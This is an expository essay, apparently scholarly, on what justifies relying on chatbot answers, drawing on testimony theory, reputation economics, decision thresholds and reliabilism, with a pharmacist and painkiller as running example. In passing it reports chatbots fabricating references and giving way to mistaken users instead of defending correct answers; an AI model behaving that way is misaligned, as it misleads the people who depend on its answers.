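# Grounds for relying on AI answers: incentives, reliability records and verification

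## What it means to rely on an answer

To rely on an answer is to act on it or form a belief from it without settling the question oneself. People rely on doctors, lawyers, encyclopedias and strangers. Since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, they have also relied on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A human adviser who gets things wrong may lose customers, money or a licence. A language model has none of these to lose, so relying on its answers requires either some other ground or someone else who is accountable for them.

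Suppose a woman on a blood thinner wants to take a painkiller for a headache. Some painkillers raise the risk of bleeding in people on blood thinners and others mostly do not, and she does not know which kind she has. She asks a pharmacist whether she can take the two together, and the pharmacist says yes. Or she asks a chatbot and gets the same answer. What would justify taking the painkiller in each case?

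A customer can rely on a pharmacist's answer because the pharmacist has years of training, a licence that a regulator could take away, a record of the customer's prescriptions, and a professional duty to ask what else the customer takes. Hardly any of this transfers to the chatbot as it stands.

### How a language model produces an answer

Developers build a language model by training a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over and over in an enormous amount of text. After each prediction, as Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues explain in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, the training program adjusts the network's weights according to the gap between the predicted token and the actual one. To answer a question, the finished model generates a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats. Developers now add further training on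 graded answers, and many systems search the web or work through intermediate steps before replying. These additions have made answers much more accurate, but false answers still look like true ones. In March 2023 one of these researchers asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa. It answered 1815, almost three centuries after his death, in a sentence as well formed as the correct one would have been. Models have improved a great deal since then, but however often a model errs, its fluency hardly varies between good answers and bad, so it gives readers little help in telling them apart.

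### Taking someone's word

The pharmacist offers testimony, in which one person tells another that something is so and the hearer forms a belief based on being told. Philosophers disagree about what this requires of the hearer.

Hume argues in *Of Miracles* that our only reason to trust a report is our experience that reports of that kind usually match the facts. He writes that we would place no confidence in people's word if experience had not taught us that they have tolerable memories and some inclination to truth, and that they are "sensible to shame, when detected in a falsehood". Our confidence in a report should therefore depend on how often similar reports have proved true. Hume suggests measuring this roughly by subtracting the contrary cases from the favourable ones. A hundred favourable cases against fifty contrary ones leave the matter doubtful, while a hundred against one give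 a fairly strong assurance.

Philosophers call this position reductionism, because it reduces the authority of testimony to perception, memory and inference. In the modern version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a hearer needs positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and those reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. The hearer must also have no outstanding reason to doubt the report. (Whether Hume held the full doctrine is open to dispute. *Is Hume really a reductivist?* (2002) makes the case that Hume had no theory of testimony and thought it natural simply to accept what one hears.)

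The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, whose book *Testimony* appeared in 1992, raised two objections to the strongest form of reductionism, which requires a hearer to first establish that testimony in general is reliable. First, nobody has personally confirmed more than a small fraction of what they have heard about history, medicine or biology. Second, people mostly check testimony by relying on other people. If one checks Alice's word with Bill, and Bill's with Carly, the supposedly independent reasons are more testimony. A reductionist can instead require only reasons to believe this speaker on this occasion, which is much less demanding but still seems too much to expect of small children learning from their parents. Coady and other non-reductionists conclude that hearers have a default right to believe what people tell them unless there is reason for doubt. Their critics reply that this right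 would extend to believing an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website.

The customer at the counter can reasonably believe the pharmacist on either theory, because she has ordinary reasons to think pharmacists know about drug interactions and no cause to doubt this one. The chatbot's user is in a weaker position. A standing right to believe what people tell us may not extend to a machine's output, because it is unclear that a machine tells anyone anything. One reason, set out in *AI assertion*, is that assertion is a practice governed by norms, and only something that others can sanction can take part in it. Heersmink and colleagues likewise hold that chatbot replies look like testimony but are not. Even if the right does extend to machines, most users know that chatbots sometimes present invented statements as fact, which is already a reason for doubt. The old dispute therefore matters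 less here than one might expect, since on both theories the user needs some positive reason to believe the answer.

A source without beliefs or sincerity may still be able to teach people things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey in which a creationist teacher faithfully teaches evolution from textbooks without believing it. Her pupils seem to gain the knowledge that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she does not know it herself. Sincerity may still matter at the origin, since the pupils' knowledge traces back to textbook writers who believed the claim. But a language model's training text also came largely from people who believed what they wrote. In both cases, it matters whether the route from those people to the listener preserves the truth, and a teacher reading from a textbook is a much simpler route than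 a network trained on billions of pages.

### Reliance without trust

People use the word "trust" for both pharmacists and chatbots, but Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) makes a useful distinction between trust and mere reliance. Trusting someone means depending on their good will, so a person who trusts can be betrayed, while a person who merely relies can only be disappointed. Kant's neighbours, for example, used his punctual habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been late and annoyed, but he would not have betrayed them. An article in The Conversation similarly contrasts a friend who lets the owner of some tulips down by carelessly letting them die with an automatic sprinkler that simply fails to come on.

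By this test, the woman with the headache can trust the pharmacist but can only rely on the chatbot. She has a grievance against the pharmacist if he or she said yes without bothering to check. If the chatbot's yes was wrong, she may have a grievance against the company that runs it, but resentment towards the program would be misplaced.

Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by whether one counts on the other person's good will, not by whether that person has something to lose. Her example is a shopkeeper whose concern for profit leads him to guard his shelves against poisoners. A customer who counts on that concern relies on him, but she trusts him only to the extent that she also counts on his not wanting her harmed. Similarly, a patient who takes a pharmacist's word because the pharmacist fears for her licence is relying on a motive, much as one relies on a clock. The threat of a lost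 reputation can therefore be a ground for reliance even where there is no good will.

The personal side of trust does not seem to give any extra reason to believe an answer, though some philosophers hold that it does. They argue that a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this assurance is part of what justifies your belief. Another of Lackey's cases, adapted here to the pharmacy, counts against this view. Another customer, next in the queue and on the same two medicines, overhears the answer. The pharmacist has assured him of nothing, yet if he knows as much about the pharmacist as the first customer does, his belief seems just as well founded as hers. The assurance seems to affect who may complain if the answer is wrong, but not how likely the answer is to be true.

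### What a layperson can know about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, set aside the general theory of testimony and asked what evidence a layperson can get when choosing between two experts who disagree. The five kinds of evidence Goldman lists are just as useful for deciding whether to rely on a single source.

*Arguments.* An expert can explain her answer, but a layperson usually cannot judge the premises or how strongly they support the conclusion. The layperson can still judge the expert's performance, such as whether she meets every objection while her rival leaves some unanswered. Goldman gives this some weight but is wary of quickness and polish, which can be coached. A chatbot will produce reasons for as long as the user asks. These are useful where they lead to something the user can look up, such as the name of the active ingredient on the box. As a performance, they are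 weaker evidence than a person's arguments, because a model can produce polished answers without effort.

*Agreement of other experts.* More voices help only if they are at least partly independent, and Goldman shows why with a little probability. How far a report should move a listener depends on a ratio: the chance of hearing that report if the claim is true, divided by the chance of hearing it if the claim is false. Suppose (the figures are only for illustration) that an adviser says "safe" nine times in ten when a combination is safe and one time in ten when it is not. The ratio is 9, and a listener who began at even odds should end at 90%. For a second adviser who agrees, the ratio becomes

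P(X says safe | safe) / P(X says safe | unsafe) × P(Y says safe | X says safe, safe) / P(Y says safe | X says safe, unsafe).

If Y is just as accurate and works independently, the second factor is also 9, the product is 81, and the listener should be almost 99% confident. If Y just repeats X, the second factor is 1 and the listener stays at 90%. The same holds if Y repeats X only some of the time, provided Y is no more likely to do so when X is right than when X is wrong. Asking one chatbot the same question twice is close to having Y repeat X. Two models from different companies, trained on overlapping text, fall somewhere between repetition and independence, and finding out where requires measurement.

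*Credentials.* Goldman treats a licence as an indirect form of agreement, because the examiners vouch that the candidate knows what they themselves know. Heersmink and colleagues report that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, passed legal and medical examinations and outscored most of the people who sat them. But an examination samples only a small part of what, say, a pharmacist must know. Examiners assume that a person who can answer the sample can manage the rest, because in people those abilities tend to go together. They may not go together in a model, so a pass is not enough to show that the model can manage the rest.

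Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A model has no salary or shareholding to protect, but the company that trains it has commercial interests, and the text it learned from reflects its writers' biases. Evidence about interests therefore still applies to AI answers, but the party to examine is the developer.

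*Track record.* Goldman thinks this may be the layperson's best evidence, and explains how a layperson can get it. Only an astronomer can predict today that an eclipse will darken a certain town on a certain date, but anybody in the town can confirm it when the date arrives. Someone who keeps being right about such things must have a way of knowing them. Of the kinds of evidence on the list, this one applies best to a model. In one respect a model is easier to check than a person, because a tester can put thousands of questions to it in an afternoon and mark the replies against known answers. The individual user sees far less. If she takes both tablets and feels fine, she has not learned that the combination was safe, since a dangerous combination also leaves most people unharmed on most evenings.

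In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new kind of difficulty. Goldman's list partly supports this conclusion, since track record still applies to a machine but the other kinds of evidence apply only in a weaker or altered form.

### How sure is sure enough

None of this yet tells the woman whether to take the tablet, because the confidence she needs depends on what she stands to gain or lose. Let a right answer bring a benefit B and a wrong one a loss L, and let doing nothing bring zero. If the answer has a chance p of being right, acting on it is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. That is positive when

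p > L / (B + L).

Suppose someone asks whether she can use yoghurt instead of buttermilk in pancakes. A good breakfast gains her 3 units, and wasting a bowl of batter loses her 1. Relying on the answer is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1/4 chance of being right, a threshold that almost any source meets.

For the painkiller, let relief from the headache be worth 1 unit. Suppose a serious bleed would be 10,000 times as bad as the relief is good, and one mistaken yes in twenty would lead to a bleed. The average loss from a mistaken yes is then 500 units, and the threshold is 500/501, or about 99.8%. A source that is right 95% of the time is excellent for the pancake question, but acting on its yes here would leave her worse off, on average, by about 24 times the value of the relief. Following a no doesn't carry this risk, because it only leaves her with the headache she already has.

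The figures are invented, but the general result doesn't depend on them. The threshold depends only on the question, so it is the same for the pharmacist and the chatbot. When the possible harm is grave, the threshold is very high, and casual experience cannot show that a source meets it. Fifty good answers in a row barely distinguish a source that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 99.9% of the time. Accountability may raise p, if an adviser who could lose her licence takes more care, and it may lower L, if somebody pays compensation afterwards, though money only partly makes up for a bleed. The formula leaves out a third option, checking the answer before acting.

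### Four views of the ground

People who disagree about relying on language models mostly disagree about what could justify the p in that formula, or about who should bear the L. One view is that advice deserves reliance only when the adviser stands to lose something by being wrong. A second is that a record of correct answers to the relevant kind of question is enough, whatever the source has at stake. This resembles process reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. A third is that users should rely on a particular answer only after checking it by means that do not depend on the model. A fourth is that users can rely on a model because the people and companies who build, sell and deploy it are responsible for what it produces.

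## The view that advice needs an adviser with something at stake

On the view that advice needs an adviser with something at stake, a pharmacist's answer is worth believing largely because she could lose something by being wrong, and a chatbot's answer is worth less because the chatbot has nothing comparable to lose.

The first argument for this view is that accountability affects who becomes an adviser, because a job that penalizes mistakes appeals most to people who expect to make few. It also gives advisers a reason to do work the customer cannot see. The woman with the headache hears only a yes, and she can't tell whether the pharmacist opened her record and checked the dose or just wanted to shorten the queue. An accountable adviser's name is attached to the claim, so anyone who doubts it knows whom to ask, and a second bad answer from the same person counts against them. If the advice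 does harm, the injured person has someone to claim compensation from.

These benefits don't always occur together. An adviser who guesses but has good insurance can compensate people for wrong answers without being accurate. The more interesting claim is that having something at stake raises p, the chance that the answer is right, and economists have worked out when it should.

### How large a stake is enough

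Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, and Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, asked why a seller would supply good quality to buyers who cannot judge it before they pay. They answered that buyers must pay somewhat more than good quality costs to produce. The seller then profits from every sale for as long as customers keep buying, and she must weigh that profit against what she could gain by cutting quality now.

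The same argument applies to advice. Suppose an adviser earns m more per period than she could elsewhere, for as long as her reputation lasts. She values income one period away at a fraction d of the same income today. In any period she can gain g by giving careless or dishonest advice, perhaps by skipping a check or taking a commission. With probability q the bad advice is discovered and her clients leave for good.

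If she stays honest, she gets m today and premiums from the next period onwards that are worth dm + d²m + d³m + … = dm/(1 − d) today. If she cheats once, she gets m + g today but keeps the later premiums only if nobody finds out, which has probability 1 − q. So she compares

honest: m + dm/(1 − d)

cheating once: m + g + (1 − q) × dm/(1 − d)

and honesty pays when

g ≤ q × dm/(1 − d).

The right-hand side is the chance of exposure multiplied by the value today of everything she would lose.

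Let the premium be 100, the discount factor 0.9 and the gain from cheating 500. The later premiums are worth 0.9 × 100/0.1 = 900. If bad advice always comes to light, the adviser would give up 900 to gain 500, so she does better by being honest. If it comes to light half the time, her expected loss is only 450 and she does better by cheating, even though her reputation is worth just as much to her. With these figures, her clients are safe only if the chance of exposure is at least 5/9, or about 56%.

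For much real advice, the chance that a mistake is exposed is far lower than that. In the painkiller example, one mistaken yes in twenty led to a bleed. If every bleed were traced to the pharmacist and nothing else exposed her mistake, q would be 0.05, and the expected loss from a careless yes would be 45. For that loss to outweigh a gain of 500, the premium would have to be about 1,111 instead of 100.

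An earlier version of Shapiro's article, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), contains essentially this condition. The premium must be at least r times what the seller saves by cutting quality, where r is the interest rate per period, or r/(1 − γ) times if quality goes unobserved with probability γ. Setting d = 1/(1 + r) and q = 1 − γ gives the formula above. Shapiro also shows that long delays before quality becomes apparent, customers who are slow to change their minds and infrequent sales all weaken reputation in the same way as a higher interest rate. Delay alone can make the gain from bad advice larger than the loss. If the adviser's error is certain to come out but her clients leave only seven periods after it, as may well happen with pension advice, the lost premiums are worth about 478 today, which is less than a gain of 500.

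Reputation disciplines an adviser only where errors come to light soon enough to matter. Much professional advice is what economists call a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even afterwards. Reputation can still have some effect there. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, modelled buyers who judge quality imperfectly after using a product, and found that better firms still end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. But a business can satisfy its customers without giving them correct answers, since a patient who feels fine after following a doctor's careless advice, for example, will probably come back.

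The size of the premium matters as well as the chance of exposure. Klein and Leffler assume that buyers tell each other everything, so a seller who cheats one customer loses them all. They show that sellers would still cheat if the price only just covered costs that they could recover by leaving the trade, because they would have no future profit to lose. Klein and Leffler find the idea in Adam Smith, who wrote that "we trust our health to the physician" and thought it unsafe to place such confidence in people of very low condition. Costs that a seller cannot recover also help to keep her honest. A pharmacist's training is partly such a cost, since she loses much of its value if she loses her licence. The model also requires that customers know who sold to them and that a disgraced seller cannot start again under a new name, but an anonymous account on a health forum meets neither condition.

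Courts and regulators can increase what an adviser stands to lose. If exposure also brings a penalty F, the condition becomes g ≤ q × (dm/(1 − d) + F). The minimum penalty that keeps the adviser honest rises as exposure becomes less likely. It is 100 when the chance of exposure is one in two, and 9,100 when the chance is one in twenty. Whether malpractice law imposes large enough penalties in practice is an empirical question.

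Having something at stake doesn't make an adviser competent. In the model, the adviser knows what good advice would be and decides whether to give it. A pharmacist who sincerely misremembers which painkiller is the dangerous one isn't cheating, and a larger fine would help only if it made her look the answer up. A language model collects no premium, so it has no reputation to protect in this sense. The company that sells it does collect one, but this gives the company a reason to prevent wrong answers only if users discover them, and most users who receive a wrong answer never find out.

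### Taking responsibility for what one says

Economists treat an adviser's stake as a reason to predict that she will behave well. Some philosophers think this misses what happens when one person tells another something. They hold the assurance view, on which a speaker takes responsibility for her words, and that is itself a reason to believe them. The case of the overhearing customer at the pharmacy counts more strongly against one version of this view than against the other.

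Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, holds that a speaker who openly takes responsibility for a statement gives the listener a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. If you see a friend go to the fridge for another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in the fridge, but your friend has not vouched for it. If your friend instead tells you there is beer in the fridge and there is none, you have grounds for complaint.

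Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, approaches the same idea by asking what a speaker has at stake. A woman sees that a man needs to know the time and tells him it is noon. He has no doubts about her watch, but he does not treat her word as any reason to think it is noon. She can fairly feel slighted, though she could not if he had merely overheard her telling someone else. Hinchman concludes that telling is an invitation to trust, and that the speaker takes on part of the responsibility for the hearer's belief. If someone later challenges that belief, the hearer can demand the speaker's reasons. Speakers who would rather avoid this responsibility can hint, which conveys the message without quite telling the hearer.

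A chatbot cannot be slighted, and complaining to it achieves nothing. If assurance were a separate ground for belief, chatbot users would lack it no matter how accurate the chatbot was. Whether that lack would matter depends on how an assurance is supposed to make a claim more credible.

In his 2020 review of Moran's later book *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Peter Graham answers on Moran's behalf. The hearer can reason that the speaker would not have exposed herself to complaint unless she could back up what she said. Bystanders can reason the same way, just as drivers can count on most cars keeping roughly to a speed limit that only the police may enforce. So the overhearing customer has the same reason to believe the pharmacist as the woman who asked does, although only she may complain. This defends Moran's version against the case, but not Hinchman's, which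 reserves the special reason for the person addressed.

This defence makes an assurance only as good as the threat behind it. If complaints are rare, or do the speaker no harm, her willingness to face them shows very little about whether she is right. This is the reputation condition again, which depends on q and the size of the penalty. An assurance therefore seems to contribute evidence after all.

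Moran objects to treating speech as evidence. A detective who learns that somebody left a footprint on purpose, in order to be believed, will trust the footprint less, and speakers always choose their words on purpose. Graham replies that whether this weakens the evidence depends on the purpose, because people also produce evidence deliberately to help others, and that doesn't make it less trustworthy. Similarly, a chatbot's answers are not discredited just because a company designed them to influence people, but what the company designed them to achieve is relevant.

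Two further cases suggest that people can learn from a speaker who gives no assurance. The first involves young children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, telling in Hinchman's sense requires both parties to recognise intentions about other people's intentions, which most children cannot do until they are five or six. Yet three-year-olds seem to learn a good deal from what their parents say. The second case, from Goldberg (2010) in *Assertion, Testimony and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, is closer to that of a chatbot. A speaker has such high standards that even her speculations are more reliable than most people's assertions, and a hearer who has kept track of them believes one. The hearer has excellent grounds, even though the speaker said she was only speculating and so guaranteed nothing. Goldberg adds that the less a speaker commits herself to, the more work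 the hearer has to do to learn from her. Someone who reads an answer above a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is in much the same position as that hearer, but few readers have kept track of how reliable the chatbot's answers are.

### The case against generated text

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this way of thinking to language models. It mainly criticizes people who publish generated text as their own, but it also advises readers not to treat such text as if a person had written it. TsviBT's premise is that readers care about the thinking behind words, so two identical texts can deserve different responses if different processes produced them.

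The obvious reply is that people can judge an argument without knowing its author. A commenter on the essay gives one example where this holds and one where it doesn't. A 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture would be just as valuable if a machine had found it. The conjecture says that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always reach 1. But a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of abuses would be worthless if a model had written it. The pharmacist's yes falls between the two. It concerns a public fact that others have established, so it doesn't need a witness, but the customer can't confirm it just by examining the answer. TsviBT thinks most of what people tell each other is at least fairly hard to verify, and the rest of the essay is about what listeners use instead.

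Listeners rely partly on reputation. They keep track of how reliable each speaker has been on different subjects, taking into account how seriously the speaker meant each claim. Someone who said "this is just a guess" loses less credibility by being wrong than someone who made a flat assertion, who can't undo the damage later by explaining that a chatbot wrote it. Rowe (2026), in *Traditional sources can be questioned, traced, and evaluated; generative AI cannot*, makes a similar complaint about AI tutors: each conversation is separate, so learners have no accumulated record to go on, and the system faces no consequences for errors. Rowe is right that the model itself faces no consequences and that learners lack a record, but testers can compile one quickly.

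TsviBT also wants to cross-examine speakers, as a court would, to clarify what they mean and check whether their claims are consistent. *Machine Testimony*, by Roth, describes legal safeguards for human assertions, such as impeachment and the hearsay rule, that are meant to let jurors assess the source. Judges have variously treated machine output as hearsay, as physical evidence or as a method behind a human expert's opinion, and Roth finds the result incoherent.

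Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot answers follow-up questions, but this helps users only if the replies separate good claims from bad ones. Rowe says models tend to give way to mistaken users when they should defend a correct answer. If "are you sure?" makes a model abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones, its backing down is no evidence that the answer was wrong, for the same reason that a second adviser who merely repeats the first adds no evidence. Rowe leaves open whether better design could cure this tendency.

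Being able to trace a claim matters because people who seem to agree independently may be repeating the same source. In TsviBT's example, David wants a group to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve, so David has one source where he thinks he has two. Generated text makes this mistake easy, since it blends what many people have written into an unsourced summary that reads like a consensus. Chatbots that search the web can attach links, and a reader who follows one may find a named person who can answer for the claim. That helps only if the link is real and the chatbot has reported the page accurately. Rowe cites consistent findings of fabricated or inaccurate references.

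The last item on TsviBT's list is correction over time. Human authors keep thinking after they publish, and may find contradictions and retract what they wrote. TsviBT argues that no mind is carrying out such investigations behind generated text. Commenters objected that this was plainly false of some models even in 2025. One described GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, writing code, looking things up and correcting itself during a task. TsviBT answered that the claim referred to investigations that produce new concepts. That makes it easier to defend but less relevant to most advice, since pharmacists, for example, don't invent concepts when they advise customers. The same commenter conceded, more usefully, that GPT-5 learned nothing from the exchange because nobody updated its weights afterwards. A pharmacist who hears that her advice put someone in hospital will probably remember it with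 the next customer, but a model corrected in one conversation may repeat the error to someone else a minute later, until the company changes something.

TsviBT also says that most people, if asked about crop rotation or seventeenth-century Spain, will admit they don't know, while models tend to produce a plausible summary. This claim rests on one person's experience, mainly in reproductive biology, with models that have since been replaced, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Still, a user would want to know whether any source, human or AI, admits when it doesn't know.

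TsviBT points out that much of the essay's case would hold even if models had minds, because generated text would still not be the testimony of the person who posted it. A commenter notes that the same is true of text by a human ghostwriter. The person who signs such text answers for words that someone else chose and that she may not have read closely. But a person who has checked a generated answer and is willing to be blamed for it can put her own reputation behind it, which again gives the reader an adviser with something at stake.

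### Testimony, quasi-testimony or neither

Some philosophers would rather create a new category for machine output than deny it any standing. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) use the term "quasi-testimony" for the idea that a device can assert or testify under some conditions without being the same as a human speaker. One difference they list is that machine assertion is scripted in advance and confined to the contexts its programmers provided for. That description fits a satnav or a station announcement, but not a chatbot, which can discuss drug interactions and then cooking in a single conversation.

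Freiman (2024) has since proposed a separate concept, AI-testimony, with three conditions. The output must state something that could be true or false, the system must generate and deliver it with no other human directly involved, and people must experience it as similar to a human's. Others doubt that the extra vocabulary is needed. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts that AI can testify and argues that quasi-testimony is an unnecessary intermediate category. A Virginia Tech thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), considers whether to revise the concept of testimony or just model AI systems as testifiers where that is useful.

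The choice of label matters little to someone deciding whether to take a tablet. Freiman's three conditions don't require accuracy or that anyone have something to lose, so a chatbot that was wrong nine times in ten could meet them all.

Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This is a strict form of the stake view, except that the people around the machine have the stake instead of the machine. Instruments are a problem for this view. Suppose a thermometer has matched a laboratory standard on a thousand occasions and its manufacturer has since gone out of business. Nobody now accepts responsibility for its readings, but a parent checking a child's fever seems entitled to believe them. Sparrow and colleagues could reply that a reading is evidence and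 not an assertion, but a user with a comparable record for a chatbot could then say that its answers are evidence too.

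## The view that a reliable source is enough

In 1973 the philosopher David Armstrong based a theory of knowledge on a comparison with thermometers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory counts a belief that doesn't rest on inference as knowledge if something about the belief guarantees its truth through the laws of nature, much as a good thermometer's reading indicates the temperature. A thermometer has no stake in the temperature it measures. If relying on a speaker can work in a similar way, a chatbot with nothing to lose can still deserve reliance, provided it is usually right.

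### Process reliabilism

Goldman (1979), in *What is Justified Belief?*, developed process reliabilism, the best-known theory of this kind. On this theory, whether a belief is justified depends on whether the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman argued that a theory of justification needs a condition on how beliefs are caused, because even a belief that is guaranteed to be true can be unjustified if it was formed in a faulty way. Suppose Nelson believes a complicated mathematical theorem that is true and could not have been false, but he arrived at it through hopelessly confused reasoning. Few people would call his belief justified.

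A speaker's motives matter to a process reliabilist only if they affect how often the speaker is right. If two pharmacists are equally accurate, one who checks the record because she fears for her licence is no better a source than one who checks it out of habit. A reliabilist can accept the economists' whole account of how reputation makes some human advisers reliable, and still deny that only reputation can make a source reliable.

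Lackey's example of a creationist schoolteacher, who teaches evolution without believing it, likewise suggests that a source needn't be sincere. Her pupils learn a good deal of biology, unlike those of a colleague who believes everything she teaches but uses a textbook full of mistakes. A defender of the stake view could reply that a sense of duty, or fear for her job, keeps the creationist accurate. That may be so, but a recording of her lessons has no duties, and pupils could learn just as much from it after she retired.

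But the teacher's reliability has limits. If a pupil asks about something the textbook doesn't cover, the teacher may answer from her religious beliefs in the same confident voice, so the pupils can't tell from how she sounds whether an answer comes from the textbook or from her beliefs.

Goldman deliberately left open whether someone with a justified belief knows that it is justified or can say why. A child can learn the temperature from a good thermometer without knowing anything about thermometers. Whether a source is reliable is therefore separate from whether the user has evidence that it is.

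Suppose an app store offers ten chatbots that answer questions about medicines. One is right 99% of the time and the other nine are right 60% of the time. Somebody picks one at random and happens to get the good one. The source is 99% reliable, but the user's evidence supports a confidence of only 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 60%, or about 64%. For a question that calls for 90% confidence, the app is good enough, but this user has no good reason yet to rely on it. (Pritchard's safety condition, that a belief formed as it was could not easily have been false, also counts against a user who could so easily have picked another app.)

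The example also exposes a difficulty within the theory. "Asking this app" is a 99% reliable process, while "asking an app picked at random" is a 64% reliable one, and the user did both. Sosa warns against describing processes so narrowly that every true belief comes from a reliable one, or so broadly, as with "perception", that the same process produces both justified and unjustified beliefs. This difficulty becomes serious for chatbots, which answer questions about almost everything.

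### Extending the theory to computers

A language model performs too many calculations for anybody to follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called such processes epistemically opaque, meaning that a person doesn't know all the steps that bear on whether the result is right. Durán and Formanek (2018) replied in *Grounds for trust* that people can be justified in believing a result without following the steps, as long as the process is reliable. They developed this view for computer simulations and called it computational reliabilism.

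They borrow an illustration from Goldman. A reliable machine can make a good cup of espresso, and so can an unreliable one, by luck. The cup is equally good either way, but only the reliable machine is likely to make another good one tomorrow.

Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require a researcher who considers a testing procedure reliable to give reasons for thinking so. Plain process reliabilism doesn't require anyone to show that a method is reliable, and they think it therefore fails to explain why scientists put so much work into testing their simulations. The researcher's reasons may themselves need support, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. In their theory, the simulation's reliability still justifies belief in its results, and the researcher's reasons are evidence of that reliability.

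*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. Durán argues that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. For this, people must have designed, coded and maintained the algorithm using what Durán calls reliability indicators, which include tests, expert knowledge and scientific debate.

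Durán treats reliability as a propensity, not merely a record of past success. An instrument is reliable if it would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases, if those cases arose. A chatbot might have answered a thousand questions about common painkillers without a mistake, even though it would get half of all questions about a rarely prescribed blood thinner wrong. Its record is perfect only because nobody has asked about that drug. Conversely, a newly trained model may be reliable before it has answered any questions from the public. On this account, a track record is evidence of reliability, but it can be misleading.

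### Signs of a reliable model

Durán sorts the indicators into three kinds, beginning with technical performance. This includes accuracy, low error rates, and the ability to handle data unlike that used in development. Testers can examine a language model without access to its inner workings by asking it questions with known answers and then varying the wording. A model that answers correctly when a question uses a painkiller's chemical name but incorrectly when it uses the brand name has a weakness that a single list of questions could miss.

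Durán thinks that accuracy is not enough, and illustrates this with a notorious experiment. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people convicted of crimes or wanted for them. Durán reports that the network put about 95% of the faces in the right group. That figure, 0.954, actually measures how often the network would score the "criminal" photograph higher when shown one from each group. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still holds that its output doesn't justify calling anyone a criminal, because the network has no connection to what researchers know about the causes of crime.

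Durán says that this holds however accurate the network is. That is hard to reconcile with the thermometer, or with Durán's own definition of reliability. A reliabilist can object more simply that success on those photographs doesn't show success in use. Suppose the police used the network in a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them criminals, and it was right about 95% of the people in each group. It would label 95 of the criminals and 495 of the 9,900 other residents as criminal, so about 84% of the people it labelled criminal would be innocent.

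This example belongs to Durán's second kind of indicator, scientific practice, which concerns whether the people who built the system used sound concepts and established knowledge. Language models fit this indicator awkwardly because developers don't write pharmacology into them, although the training text contains a great deal of it. A company can bring its product closer to established practice by having the model look up drug interactions in a maintained database and by having pharmacists design the tests. Durán also allows that a system that only finds patterns in data can produce justified results if scientists later assess them against other knowledge. A new drug suggested by such a system would become credible after clinical trials. But this justifies belief only in the suggestion that scientists assessed, so it doesn't help someone who has just received a new answer.

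The third kind of indicator is social. Scientists and other users debate a system's results, try to reproduce them, and accept or reject them. Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches a network of known links between drugs, genes and diseases. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Other researchers then warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The debate helped establish which patients the recommendation suited.

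People's acceptance of a source counts in its favour only if they would have noticed its mistakes. Hundreds of millions of people have accepted chatbots, but most are in no position to notice the mistakes. Acceptance by just fifty pharmacists who had compared a chatbot's answers with their own references would be much better evidence.

Durán often writes as though the indicators make an algorithm reliable. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) instead describes them as evidence of reliability that later findings can overturn. This seems the better description. Some of the practices do improve a system, as when programmers find and fix a fault. But a favourable debate among scientists gives people more reason to believe a model without making it more accurate, just as a laboratory certificate gives them more reason to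 believe a thermometer without changing its readings.

### Believing a result and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They imagine "dose-AI", a system that calculates chemotherapy doses in a way no doctor can follow. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system is reliable. The evidence for this comes from the four sources that Durán and Formanek listed:

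- verification, which compares the program's solutions with known ones, and validation, which compares its results with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on some artificial feature of the model
- a history of which methods have succeeded and failed
- the judgement of experts

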